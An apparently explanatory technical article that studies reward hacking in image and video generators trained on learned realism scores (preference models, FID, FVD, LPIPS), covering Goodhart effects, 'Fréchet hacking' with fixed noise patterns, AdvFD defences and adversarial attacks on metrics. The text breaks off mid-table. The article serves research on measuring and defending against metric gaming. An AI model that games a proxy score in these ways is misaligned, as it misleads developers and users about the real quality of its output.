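# Training image and video generators on learned realism scores, and what they exploit

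## What realism metrics measure and how models are trained against them

An image or video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt, and sometimes a starting picture, into new images or clips. Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or clip remains. They learn to do this from very large collections of real images and video. This first stage of training teaches the generator only to imitate its training data, including any cluttered scenes and bad snapshots.

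Developers usually want something better than a typical picture from the web, so they add a second training stage, called post-training. They adjust the finished generator, called the base model, until its output scores higher on a realism metric, which is a learned model or statistic that assigns generated output a number for how real or how good it looks. When training aims to raise that number, the number is called a reward. Work of this kind has grown quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 around a single training method, Flow-GRPO.

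The weak point is the realism score, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs, but nobody has a formula for a good picture. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that image rewards are either models fitted to a finite set of human choices or rules that check one attribute, such as whether the lettering on a sign is legible. Both kinds of reward are proxies for what people want.

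### Liked, real-looking, correct

A single "quality" score tends to mix up three properties: whether people like an image or video, whether it looks to a viewer like a real recording (perceptual realism), and whether the scene and its motion obey the laws of optics and mechanics (physical correctness). Physical correctness does not depend on what any viewer notices.

People can easily prefer a less realistic image. A picture of a mountain lake at sunset, with glowing colours and every pine needle sharp, may win most votes against a plain photograph of the same lake, though few people would take it for a photograph. A dim phone picture of a car park looks real, but nobody would choose it as a favourite. Training on preference scores can push a generator towards pictures like the sunset. When Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on one such score in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion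 Models on Differentiable Rewards*, its pictures generally became more colourful and less photorealistic.

A clip of a glass tipping over on a kitchen table might have the grain and wobble of a home video, but show the puddle spreading long after the glass is empty. A casual viewer would take it for a real recording, even though it violates conservation of mass. A physics simulation of grey spheres bouncing on a white plane has the opposite fault, because its motion is accurate to several decimal places but it doesn't look like filmed footage.

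### The families of metric

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because shifting a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel. Most metrics therefore start with a feature extractor, a trained network that turns an image or video into a list of numbers reflecting its texture, shape and content.

Some metrics measure the distance between two sets of images. The best known, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), passes many real and many generated images through a feature extractor and compares the mean and spread of the two sets of features. FID is computed over a whole set rather than a single image, so a generator that repeatedly makes the same flawless photograph scores badly.

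When an original exists, as in restoring a damaged photograph, a metric can compare the output's features with those of the original. LPIPS is the usual choice. A good score means the output is close to the original, which is different from looking plausible.

Preference models predict human choices. Developers show people two images made from the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to give each image a score that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

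$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c)\right)}}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score doesn't measure an amount of quality. The training data also covers only images that people compared, so the network has to extrapolate for anything unlike them. Even on ordinary images, accuracy varies a good deal between models. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four scoring models on human preference data. CLIP, a general network for matching pictures to text, predicted the human choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The preference model HPS reached 73%, and the two best models reached about 88%.

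An AI-image detector is a classifier that estimates the probability that an image came from a generator rather than a camera, and a developer can reward a generator when that probability is low. This reward comes closest in intent to perceptual realism. But a detector may rely on faint statistical traces that people can't see, so an image may fool a detector but not a person, or the reverse.

The last family is the vision-language judge, a model that takes in images or video and answers questions about them in place of a human rater. It is flexible because users can ask it about specific details, such as whether water behaves properly, though its answers may be wrong. It also makes it easy to combine different qualities into one score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to score images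 out of 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and then averaged the scores. With this kind of average, a high score for emotional resonance can offset a low score for consistency.

### Three ways to push a score up

The mildest method leaves the generator unchanged. It generates $N$ images from a prompt, scores them all and keeps the best. With the usual deterministic sampling, the starting noise determines the final image, so Ma and colleagues treat this as a search for good noise. The base model could have produced any image this method returns. Even so, when they selected strongly for a classifier's confidence in each image, the selected images became less varied, an effect they called "verifier hacking".

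A second method uses the metric's gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to each pixel would raise the score. This gradient can be computed because the metric is itself a neural network. Clark and colleagues generate an image, compute the gradient, carry it backwards through the denoising steps into the generator's weights, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Carrying it through all fifty steps takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, and they found that using only the last step raised the score most for a given amount of computing time. On a score for aesthetic quality, the method was more than 200 times as fast as an earlier reinforcement learning method. Developers have since extended it to video, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such systems, VADER and T2V-Turbo.

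Reinforcement learning needs only the score and not its gradient, so it also works with rules such as counting the objects in a picture. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought to flow models, the generator makes a group of $G$ images from one prompt, the metric scores them, and each image $i$ receives an "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

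Training then makes the denoising steps that led to above-average scores more likely and those that led to below-average scores less likely, and it limits how much each update can change the model. Flow models normally use no randomness after the starting noise, which gives this kind of training little variation to learn from. The method therefore adds fresh noise at each step.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give tiny differences in score the same weight as large ones. Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and so do four images with scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.501 and 0.502. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the causes of trouble in image generators, because training can optimize for meaningless differences when the candidates are practically tied.

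Good rewards are harder to build for video. According to *Video Generation Models* (2026), this is why PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that relies on a separate reward model, is fairly rare in video generation. Many developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected clips.

### The penalty for drifting

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

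$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the outputs of the two differ in distribution. The best possible solution has a simple form, which He and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

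If the base model produces two images equally often and one scores a point higher, the tuned model produces the higher-scoring image 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. An image that has zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever its score.

The argument for keeping the tuned model close to the base model is that a proxy typically correlates with true quality on the base model's outputs but may lose that correlation elsewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. The drawback is that the base model is mediocre, which is the reason for tuning it. He et al. found it enough to penalise roughly the tenth of samples with the most suspicious scores, those the reward ranked far higher than other scoring models did.

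Researchers disagree about whether the penalty has any benefit over stopping training early. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found no such benefit in language models. True quality depended only on how far the model had drifted, with or without a penalty, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, a well-chosen penalty let an image model reach the same high reward without losing image quality, although training took longer. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) also reports a benefit from a moderate penalty on a newer image model. The image experiments measured quality largely with other automatic scores, which could share the reward's blind spots.

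### Reward hacking, and the best of a hundred

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was supposed to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true objective. They show that if every possible randomised policy is allowed, no proxy that really differs from the true reward is unhackable unless one of the two is constant. Hacking is therefore almost always possible, but how much of it a given optimiser does still has to be measured. In practice, people look for scores that rise while human judges, or a held-out evaluator (a metric not used in training), rate the images worse.

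The mildest form of the problem occurs without any exploit. Suppose each image has a true quality $Q$ and the metric gives it a score $S = Q + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of $Q$ and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that we generate 100 images and keep the one with the highest score.

The score has variance 2, hence a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. To find the quality behind it, use the formula that Gao and colleagues give for this case (with means of zero):

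$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The true quality of the winner is therefore only about 1.77. The other half of its score is error, because the metric happened to overrate that image. Selection still helped, since the winner is well above average, but a perfect metric would have found an image with a true quality of 2.51. If the metric were noisier, with an error variance of 3 instead of 1, the winning score would rise to about 5 and the true quality would drop to about 1.25.

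### When the optimiser can look for errors

In that example more selection always helps. The best of 10,000 would score about 5.4 and have a true quality of about 2.7. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a version of this without assuming independence: if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, optimising the proxy also improves the goal. Real metrics do worse. In language-model experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Its score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. They point out that well-behaved noise cannot produce such a fall.

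With a small change to the example, searching through more images can lower the winner's true quality. Suppose one image in a thousand is an outlier whose true quality averages 3 below the norm and whose score averages 10, with the same spread around those averages. A set of 100 images usually contains no outliers, and the winner's expected quality falls only from 1.77 to about 1.3. A set of 10,000 contains about ten, one of them almost always wins, and the winner's expected quality is around −1.9. The metric and the rate of its errors are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the amount of searching.

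Realism metrics tend to misjudge some unusual images and videos because they are reliable only near their training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two effects. Choosing basketball players by height alone leads to some disappointing picks because height predicts skill imperfectly, but a statistician can allow for that. The results of pushing a measure beyond the range where the correlation held are harder to anticipate, because behaviour may change sharply there.

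Training can steer a generator toward an exploit that sampling would find only by chance. In reinforcement learning, an exploit that turns up once in a group receives a large advantage, so it becomes more common in the next round and is rewarded again. The gradient method can find an exploit without sampling one first. For example, a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds three million numbers. If a score adds up small, equally weighted contributions from all of them, nudging each number slightly up or down at random typically changes the score by about 1,700 times the effect of one nudge (the square root of three million), because most of the effects cancel. Nudging each number in the direction that raises the score changes it by three million times the effect of one nudge. The change to each pixel is equally small in both cases, and a viewer might notice neither.

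This is the mechanism behind adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in image generators is the same phenomenon, with the generator as the attacker. During one training run, they measured how steeply the reward fell when they slightly changed the generated images in the direction that lowered it most. Two other preference models tended to rate the images lower when the fall was steeper, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. The steepness and the ratings may simply have drifted as training went on, so these correlations are weak evidence by themselves. Stronger evidence comes from their remedy, which was to reward the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of each image. This improved the other scores as well.

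Clark and colleagues used their gradient method to train a generator so that a classifier would label its pictures of a mouse as a cat. The pictures kept the shape of a mouse but took on cat-like texture, which showed how much the classifier relied on texture. Because a generator cannot set pixels one by one as an ordinary attacker can, its exploits may appear as visible changes of style.

Sampling can also exploit a learned score, and training against one can still improve quality. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$N$ and reinforcement learning produced fairly similar true quality at equal proxy scores, and that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak before it declined. Best-of-$N$ drifts from the base model by $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 for a hundred samples and 8.2 for ten thousand, so each further step requires many times more images than the one before. Reinforcement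 learning has no such limit and, without a penalty, keeps drifting for as long as developers run it.

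## Fréchet Inception Distance used as a training loss

For nearly a decade, researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare finished generators. They kept designs that lowered it but seldom trained on it directly, because estimating it reliably requires tens of thousands of images. In April 2026, a method called FD-loss removed that obstacle. It produced generators with record scores and let researchers see what a generator does when it is trained to lower FID.

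### From two sets of images to one number

The calculation starts with a set of real images and a set of generated ones, usually about 50,000. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. The layer just before the classification outputs 2,048 numbers per image, which are the image's features.

The next step fits a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, to each set of features. The fit needs only the mean of each feature, collected in a list $\mu$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, the distance is

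$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result is the cost of turning one Gaussian into the other by moving its points as little as possible, with cost measured as the average squared distance moved.

With a single feature, the matrices become ordinary variances and the formula shrinks to

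$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2-2\sigma_r\sigma_g=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

or the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real photographs average 0.5 on some feature with a standard deviation of 0.2, and generated ones average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

FID compares only the means and covariances of the two sets of features. Suppose one feature's values in real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator produces only the values −1 and +1, half the time each. The generated values also average 0, and each lies exactly 1 from that average, so their standard deviation is also 1. The distance for this feature is zero, although the generator never produces the values near 0 that are most common in real images. If the feature tracked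 brightness, every generated picture would be either dim or bright, and none would be ordinary. Such a mismatch is harder to hide across 2,048 features, because FID also compares about two million covariances. But different distributions can still have the same means and covariances, and FID uses only features that helped Inception-v3 tell ImageNet categories apart.

### Early warnings

An older metric, the Inception Score, uses the same classifier but no real images. It is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many categories, and it can't exceed 1,000. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) slightly altered pictures from an existing generator to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen category, cycling through all the categories. The altered pictures scored 900, when the best published scores were around 10, but looked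 no more natural than before. They also warned that choosing between models by their score would push the field toward the same kind of result, only more slowly.

FID compares generated images with real ones, which rules out that trick. But ImageNet has no category for people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most, and found that they were mostly outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties. They then discarded generated portraits until the ImageNet classifier's top guesses had the same distribution as for real portraits. That lowered FID by 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70, without any change to the generator. The same distance computed with features from the text-matching network CLIP fell by less than 1%.

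### Making the distance trainable

A training step handles perhaps a thousand images, which is too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features, and computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would need far too much computation. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the distance on a large pool of recent images but computes gradients only through the newest ones.

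The method computes the feature statistics of the real photographs once and stores them, so training itself uses no real images. At each step the generator makes 1,024 pictures, and their features replace the oldest 1,024 in a queue of, say, 50,000. The method calculates the Fréchet distance for the whole queue but sends the gradient back only through the new pictures. If a feature averages 0.6 over the queue and 0.5 over the real photographs, the gradient lowers it slightly in every new picture, without requiring any picture to match a particular photograph. A variant replaces the queue with a running average that keeps 99.9% of the old statistics at each step and takes 0.1% from the new batch.

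Yang and colleagues tried both the queue and the running average on pMF-B, the smallest in a family of generators that make an image in a single pass through the network. The model's FID was 3.31 at the start. Training on each batch's own statistics worsened it to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89 and the running average lowered it to 0.81. The largest model in the family, pMF-H, reached 0.72.

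The 50,000 real photographs that ImageNet sets aside for validation score worse than that, with an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. By this measure, the generated pictures resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs from ImageNet do.

### The same pictures under six feature extractors

Yang and colleagues did not conclude that their pictures were better than real. They repeated the measurement with other feature extractors. Raw distances from different extractors are on very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance that real validation photographs get from the same extractor $\phi$:

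$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training photographs})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation photographs},\ \text{training photographs})}$$

They then averaged this ratio over six extractors: Inception-v3, CLIP and four newer networks (ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP). Real validation photographs score exactly 1, and higher scores are worse.

| Images | Extractors used in training | Passes per picture | FID | Six-extractor ratio |
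|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | – | – | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-H | none (base model) | 1 | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H | Inception | 1 | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | 1 | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-B | none (base model) | 200 | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| JiT-B | Inception | 1 | 0.76 | 22.48 |
| JiT-B | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | 1 | 1.00 | 5.53 |

The model with the record FID of 0.72 is, on average, almost five times as far from the training photographs as real photographs are. Training on Inception features still helped pMF-H, lowering this ratio from 6.87 to 4.86. For JiT-B, a generator from a different family, it lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised the ratio from 15.65 to 22.48.

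The two JiT-B models also differ in speed. The base model refines a picture over 50 steps, which take 200 passes through the network. FD-loss converted it into a model that needs one pass, and some quality is lost in that conversion. Training with FD-loss still greatly improved one-pass generation. Used in a single pass without further training, the larger JiT-L produced little more than noise, with an FID of 292 and a ratio of 215, and training on Inception features brought these to 0.77 and 12.86. But anyone who looked only at FID would have thought the fast JiT-B much better than the slow original, although the wider set of extractors rated it much worse.

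In another run, they trained pMF-B with a queue of 500,000 features, so long that many came from outdated versions of the generator. With no change in speed, FID still improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but the six-extractor ratio worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

The six-extractor ratio is not a neutral measure either for models trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features, because those are three of its six extractors. The pMF-H model with an overall ratio of 1.89 had ratios of 0.35 for MAE and 0.46 for Inception, both better than real photographs score, but 5.77 for CLIP, which was not used in training. The base model's CLIP ratio was 11.68, so the improvement carried over to CLIP, but a large gap remained.

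Yang and colleagues therefore also asked seventeen people to compare pairs of unlabelled grids, each with nine pictures from the same category, and choose the one with higher visual fidelity. Across 2,929 votes, participants preferred the trained models to their base models in all three families tested. They also preferred real photographs to every generator, including pMF-H, which came closest. The models in this study were trained on three extractors, so the votes don't cover the model trained on Inception features alone, which reached an FID of 0.72. But the pMF-H they saw had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the real photographs.

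FID can also rank models in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues trained one version of pMF-B on SigLIP features alone and another on Inception features. The SigLIP version generated objects with better structure, even though its FID more than doubled to 7.71 and the Inception version's was 0.81.

They also deliberately pushed the Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, up from 255, and an FID of 2.09, still better than the base model's. But its pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and its six-extractor ratio was 50.66. Here the generator itself had learned to produce bad pictures that score well, whereas Barratt and Sharma had altered finished pictures one at a time.

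### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) named this form of reward hacking "Fréchet hacking", in which the trained distance keeps falling while the pictures stay the same or get worse. To demonstrate it, they froze the generator, pMF-B, and learned a single noise pattern to add to every picture it made, with the sole aim of lowering FID. The pattern cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it covered the pictures in plainly visible fine-grained artifacts.

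Making every picture worse in the same way therefore lowered FID by almost a quarter. This works because FID depends only on the pictures' features. If the features of generated pictures are slightly off on average, adding a fixed pattern that shifts them back toward those of real pictures will lower the distance, whatever the pattern looks like. The pattern works much like an adversarial example, except that it is visible and targets the statistics of a whole set of images rather than the label of one.

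Gao, Zhou and colleagues found the same split in ordinary training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception distance improved by 29.4% while the CLIP distance worsened by 8.5%. Both versions make a picture in one pass, so speed can't explain the difference. CLIP has faults too, and 8.5% is a modest change, but there was no sign outside Inception's features that the large improvement was real.

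### A feature extractor that keeps learning

Adding more extractors makes hacking harder, because a picture has to satisfy all of them at once. Yang and colleagues trained on three extractors. But the extractors stay fixed, so the generator can still make any error that all of them miss without raising the loss. The AdvFD method adds one extractor that changes during training.

It alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distances, with the extractors fixed, and updating the extra extractor to increase the distance between real and generated pictures, with the generator fixed. If the generator had begun to add a noise pattern like the one above, the extractor update would tend to change the features so that the noise increased the distance, and the generator would then have to remove the noise.

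This setup resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies. A discriminator usually gives each image a single score, whereas the AdvFD extractor gives each image a list of features. The fixed Fréchet formula then compares the statistics of these features for the real and generated images.

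The extractor is trained to increase the distance, and it can do this just by making all its features larger. Doubling every feature multiplies the distance by four but adds no information about the pictures. To prevent this, the method rescales the features at each step so that, across the real photographs, they have a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation with each other. Without this correction, training collapsed and JiT-B ended with an FID of 10.69.

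With the correction, AdvFD improved on plain FD-loss for all six generators tested. The most informative figure is a ratio over the three extractors that neither method trained on (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). For JiT-B, it fell from 8.45 with FD-loss to 6.03 with AdvFD. It also fell from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for pMF-H. Adding an ordinary discriminator to FD-loss raised JiT-B's ratio slightly, from 8.45 to 8.90.

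The extra extractor worked best when it started as a copy of Inception-v3, the network that had been so easy to exploit. Gao, Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness comes from keeping an extractor frozen rather than from Inception itself. They also ran two controls on JiT-B. Keeping the extra extractor frozen gave a ratio of 8.71, and running plain FD-loss for as long as AdvFD takes gave 8.63, both slightly worse than the original 8.45. These controls are weaker evidence than they appear, because the distances the generator was training on also got worse (FID rose from 1.00 to 1.62 and 1.71), which suggests unstable training rather than an exploit. The main evidence for AdvFD is its results on the three held-out extractors and sample pictures with cleaner textures. On those extractors, even its best model is still 2.5 times as far from the training photographs as other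 real photographs are.

### What moves the number

A developer can't tell from a single distance what is wrong with the pictures. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into parts. If the features were uncorrelated, FID would be a sum of one-feature distances like the one worked out above. To handle correlated features, Lee and Kim take the way of moving one Gaussian onto the other that has the smallest mean squared movement, and measure how much of that movement lies along each direction in feature space. Over any full set of perpendicular directions, the parts add up to the whole distance.

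They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, and compared its pictures with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. FID was 14.6. A single direction accounted for 24% of it, and the next largest accounted for 3.8%. To interpret the main direction, they used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 visual concepts, such as brightness and depth of field, and checked which concepts matched it best. The closest was simplicity of composition, which runs from cluttered scenes to a single clean subject, and the generated pictures were simpler than the photographs. The match is approximate, but the main direction had a similar meaning when they repeated the analysis with DINOv2 features.

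When Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses more denoising steps, its pictures are known to score higher on ImageReward, a preference model, but have a worse FID against COCO. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the simplicity direction. With more steps, the pictures moved further towards clean, single-subject compositions, whereas COCO photographs are cluttered.

FID correctly measures a real difference between the generated set and COCO, whose images are more cluttered. But this difference has little to do with whether any one picture could pass for a photograph. A generator trained to lower FID would improve its score a lot by adding clutter, just as one trained on preference scores may improve its score by removing it.

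The choice of reference pictures matters as much as the choice of extractor. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss on a newer text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with two different reference sets. The model's pictures looked photographic when the reference set was three million photographs from the web, and looked like stylised illustrations when it was sixty thousand pictures made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. FD-loss makes pictures resemble the reference set, so it produces realism only if that set consists of ordinary photographs.

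### Why the video version favours good frames over good motion

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to whole clips. Its usual feature extractor is I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in the Kinetics-400 video dataset. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested how much FVD responds to motion. They warped or blurred the frames of real clips to make two sets. In one set, every frame of a clip received the same damage, while in the other the damage changed at random from frame to frame, so the clip flickered. Individual frames were equally damaged in both sets, and image FID differed by about 1% at most.

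The flicker raised FVD by 14 to 18% on four of the six video collections, by only 3.6% on a collection of face videos, and by 36% on time-lapse footage of skies. In a separate demonstration, Ge and colleagues made the flickering clips slightly less warped than the steady ones. The flickering set got the better FVD, 310.52 against 317.10, although the flicker was plain to see. They also generated many clips in which nothing moved, and lowered FVD drastically just by choosing the right subset.

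Ge and colleagues attribute this to I3D's training task, which was to classify Kinetics videos. Only one Kinetics category involves a saxophone, so a network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument alone and ignore the player's movements. They recomputed FVD with VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. On warped clips, the flicker raised FVD five times as much with VideoMAE-v2 as with I3D. Further comparisons between networks suggested that this greater sensitivity came more from the training method than from the network's size.

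Lee and Kim quantified the bias by identifying the ten directions most associated with damage to the frames and the ten most associated with flicker, then measuring how much of the flickering clips' distance from real video lay along each group. The groups overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%. For blurred clips, 66% of the distance measured with I3D lay along the frame-damage directions and 27% along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. Clips from an actual generator, ModelScope, showed a similar but weaker shift, from 29% and 15% with I3D to about 10% each with VideoMAE-v2. Using FVD with I3D as a training loss would therefore mostly push a generator to improve how single frames look. VideoMAE-v2 would push it harder to remove flicker, but a clip without flicker can still show impossible motion, such as water running uphill.

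### The case for training on it anyway

Despite this, developers have continued to train on Fréchet distance. By October 2026, *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) had applied the idea to the decoder, the part of many generators that turns a compressed picture into pixels, and *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) had used FD-loss as one of several ways to improve a one-step generator. Developers use FD-loss because it makes a slow generator fast without a teacher model to copy, it needs no human ratings, and the people in Yang and colleagues' study preferred its results to those of the base models.

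The best evidence that training on Fréchet distance can improve more than how images look comes from medicine. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this loss to tune generators that produce a scan to match a given outline of organs and tumours. They then trained separate networks on the synthetic scans to find tumours, and tested those networks on real patients' scans. A generator can't raise this result just by exploiting a feature extractor, because the final test compares the tumour a network marks with the true one.

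On LiTS, a set of liver CT scans, the Dice score rose from 46.9 with ordinary synthetic scans to 52.3 with the tuned ones. This score measures the overlap between the marked and the true tumour out of 100. On a second liver set it rose from 60.9 to 64.5. For brain tumours, tuning raised the overlap scores a little, but rotating, flipping and distorting the real scans did slightly better.

Both the mean and covariance terms of the Fréchet formula mattered. When Marshall and colleagues matched only the feature means on LiTS, the tumour score dropped to 27.3, far below the result without tuning. Matching only the covariances gave 41.7.

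The choice of extractor mattered just as much. The gain on the liver scans came from MedDINOv3, a network trained on abdominal CT images. With Inception-v3, which was trained on everyday photographs, the tumour score was 44.5 on LiTS and 55.8 on the second liver set, both lower than without tuning. Marshall and colleagues chose the best of four extractors for each dataset using the same segmentation results they report, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new patients. A developer working with a new kind of image would need a test like theirs to tell whether an extractor helps or harms, because the distance the generator is trained to reduce will usually fall either way.

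## Perceptual similarity scores and restored photographs

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares a restored photograph with the original. Fréchet distance compares whole sets of pictures, so it can't measure whether one restored photograph matches the photographed scene. Developers use LPIPS both to grade restoration models and to train them. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

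### How LPIPS compares two pictures

Blurring a photograph spoils it for a viewer but changes most pixels only a little, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison barely registers the damage. LPIPS instead compares what a trained image classifier, usually AlexNet or VGG, computes from each picture. The classifier works in layers. At every position in the picture, each layer produces a list of numbers, called channels, that respond to patterns such as edges or textures. For two pictures $x$ and $x_0$, the distance is

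$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ is the list of channel values for $x$ at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ is the same for $x_0$. The list $w_l$ gives each channel a weight. The formula squares the weighted differences, averages them over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions in the layer, and adds up the layers. Suppose a position has two channels, with values 0.6 and 0.8 in one picture and 0.8 and 0.6 in the other. With both weights at 1, the position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Halving the first weight lowers this to 0.05.

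The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two damaged versions and asked which was closer to the original. The damage ranged from noise and blur to the typical errors of neural networks. They collected 484,000 of these judgements. They kept the classifier fixed and adjusted only these weights, so that a small extra network could predict people's choices from the two distances. For VGG, this meant fitting 1,472 weights.

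People often disagree about such patches, so a typical person would score only 73.9% against the pooled votes. Pixel distance scored 63.2%, and SSIM, a widely used hand-designed measure, scored 63.1%. AlexNet's features scored 68.9% before any fitting, about halfway between pixel distance and a typical person. Fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 points on the outputs of real algorithms, such as those for enlarging or deblurring pictures. When Zhang and colleagues used the judgements to retrain the whole classifier, the score improved on the types of damage used in training but got worse on the outputs of real algorithms.

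### Small changes that reverse the score

LPIPS is built on a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) measured how easily they could reverse the choices of LPIPS and other metrics. They took 12,227 cases from Zhang and colleagues' collection in which all five voters had picked the same version as closer to the original. They then altered that version until the metric rated it as more distant than the other.

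One attack used the metric's gradient to change every pixel by at most about 4 of 255 brightness levels, in up to 30 small steps. Another changed a single pixel, using only the metric's scores and no access to its inner workings. The table gives the share of choices that each attack reversed, counting only cases where the metric's choice matched people's before the attack. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are two other learned metrics.

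| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Reversed by nudging all pixels | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
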